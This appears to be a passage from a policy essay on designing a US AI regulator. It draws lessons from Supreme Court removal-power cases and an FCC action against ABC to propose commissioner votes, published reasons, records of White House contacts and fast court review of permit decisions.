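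Commissioners are also less independent of the president than they look. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without good cause. The Court has since narrowed that protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it refused to extend the protection to an agency with a single director. In 2025, it let Trump keep dismissed members of several commissions out of office while their lawsuits continued. One of those lawsuits, *Trump v. Slaughter*, put *Humphrey's Executor* in question.

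The FCC's position is even weaker, because the Communications Act has never contained a clause protecting commissioners from dismissal. In December 2025 Carr told senators that the FCC was not an independent agency, and the agency removed the word "independent" from its website the same day. Congress could include a protection clause for an AI commission, but it should design the rest of the statute assuming that the president can dismiss any commissioner. Requiring the commissioners to hold a recorded vote before the agency refuses or suspends a permit would at least stop the chairman from doing so through the staff.

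The FCC's published reasons helped ABC, even though ABC considered them a pretext. The FCC had said that early renewal was essential to an investigation, so AliKhan could compare that claim with the timing, the president's posts and the FCC's other tools. An AI regulator should also have to publish its reasons, without dangerous technical details, and record every contact with the White House about a particular developer. Officials could still phone the regulator, but leaving a call out of the record would itself be evidence.

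**Court review** finally stopped the ABC order, 99 days after the lawsuit and 211 days after the order was issued. ABC says it was changing programmes during that time. A developer that had to halt a 100-day training run on the day it sued would have lost 99 days, about the length of the run. Some of the delay came from a dispute over which court should hear the case. Congress could avoid that dispute by naming one court in the statute and letting a developer go there as soon as officials threatened its permit. AliKhan's next-business-day rule would also be worth copying. The judges would need security clearances for their staff and access to technical experts, or they would have little choice but to accept the regulator's account of the danger.
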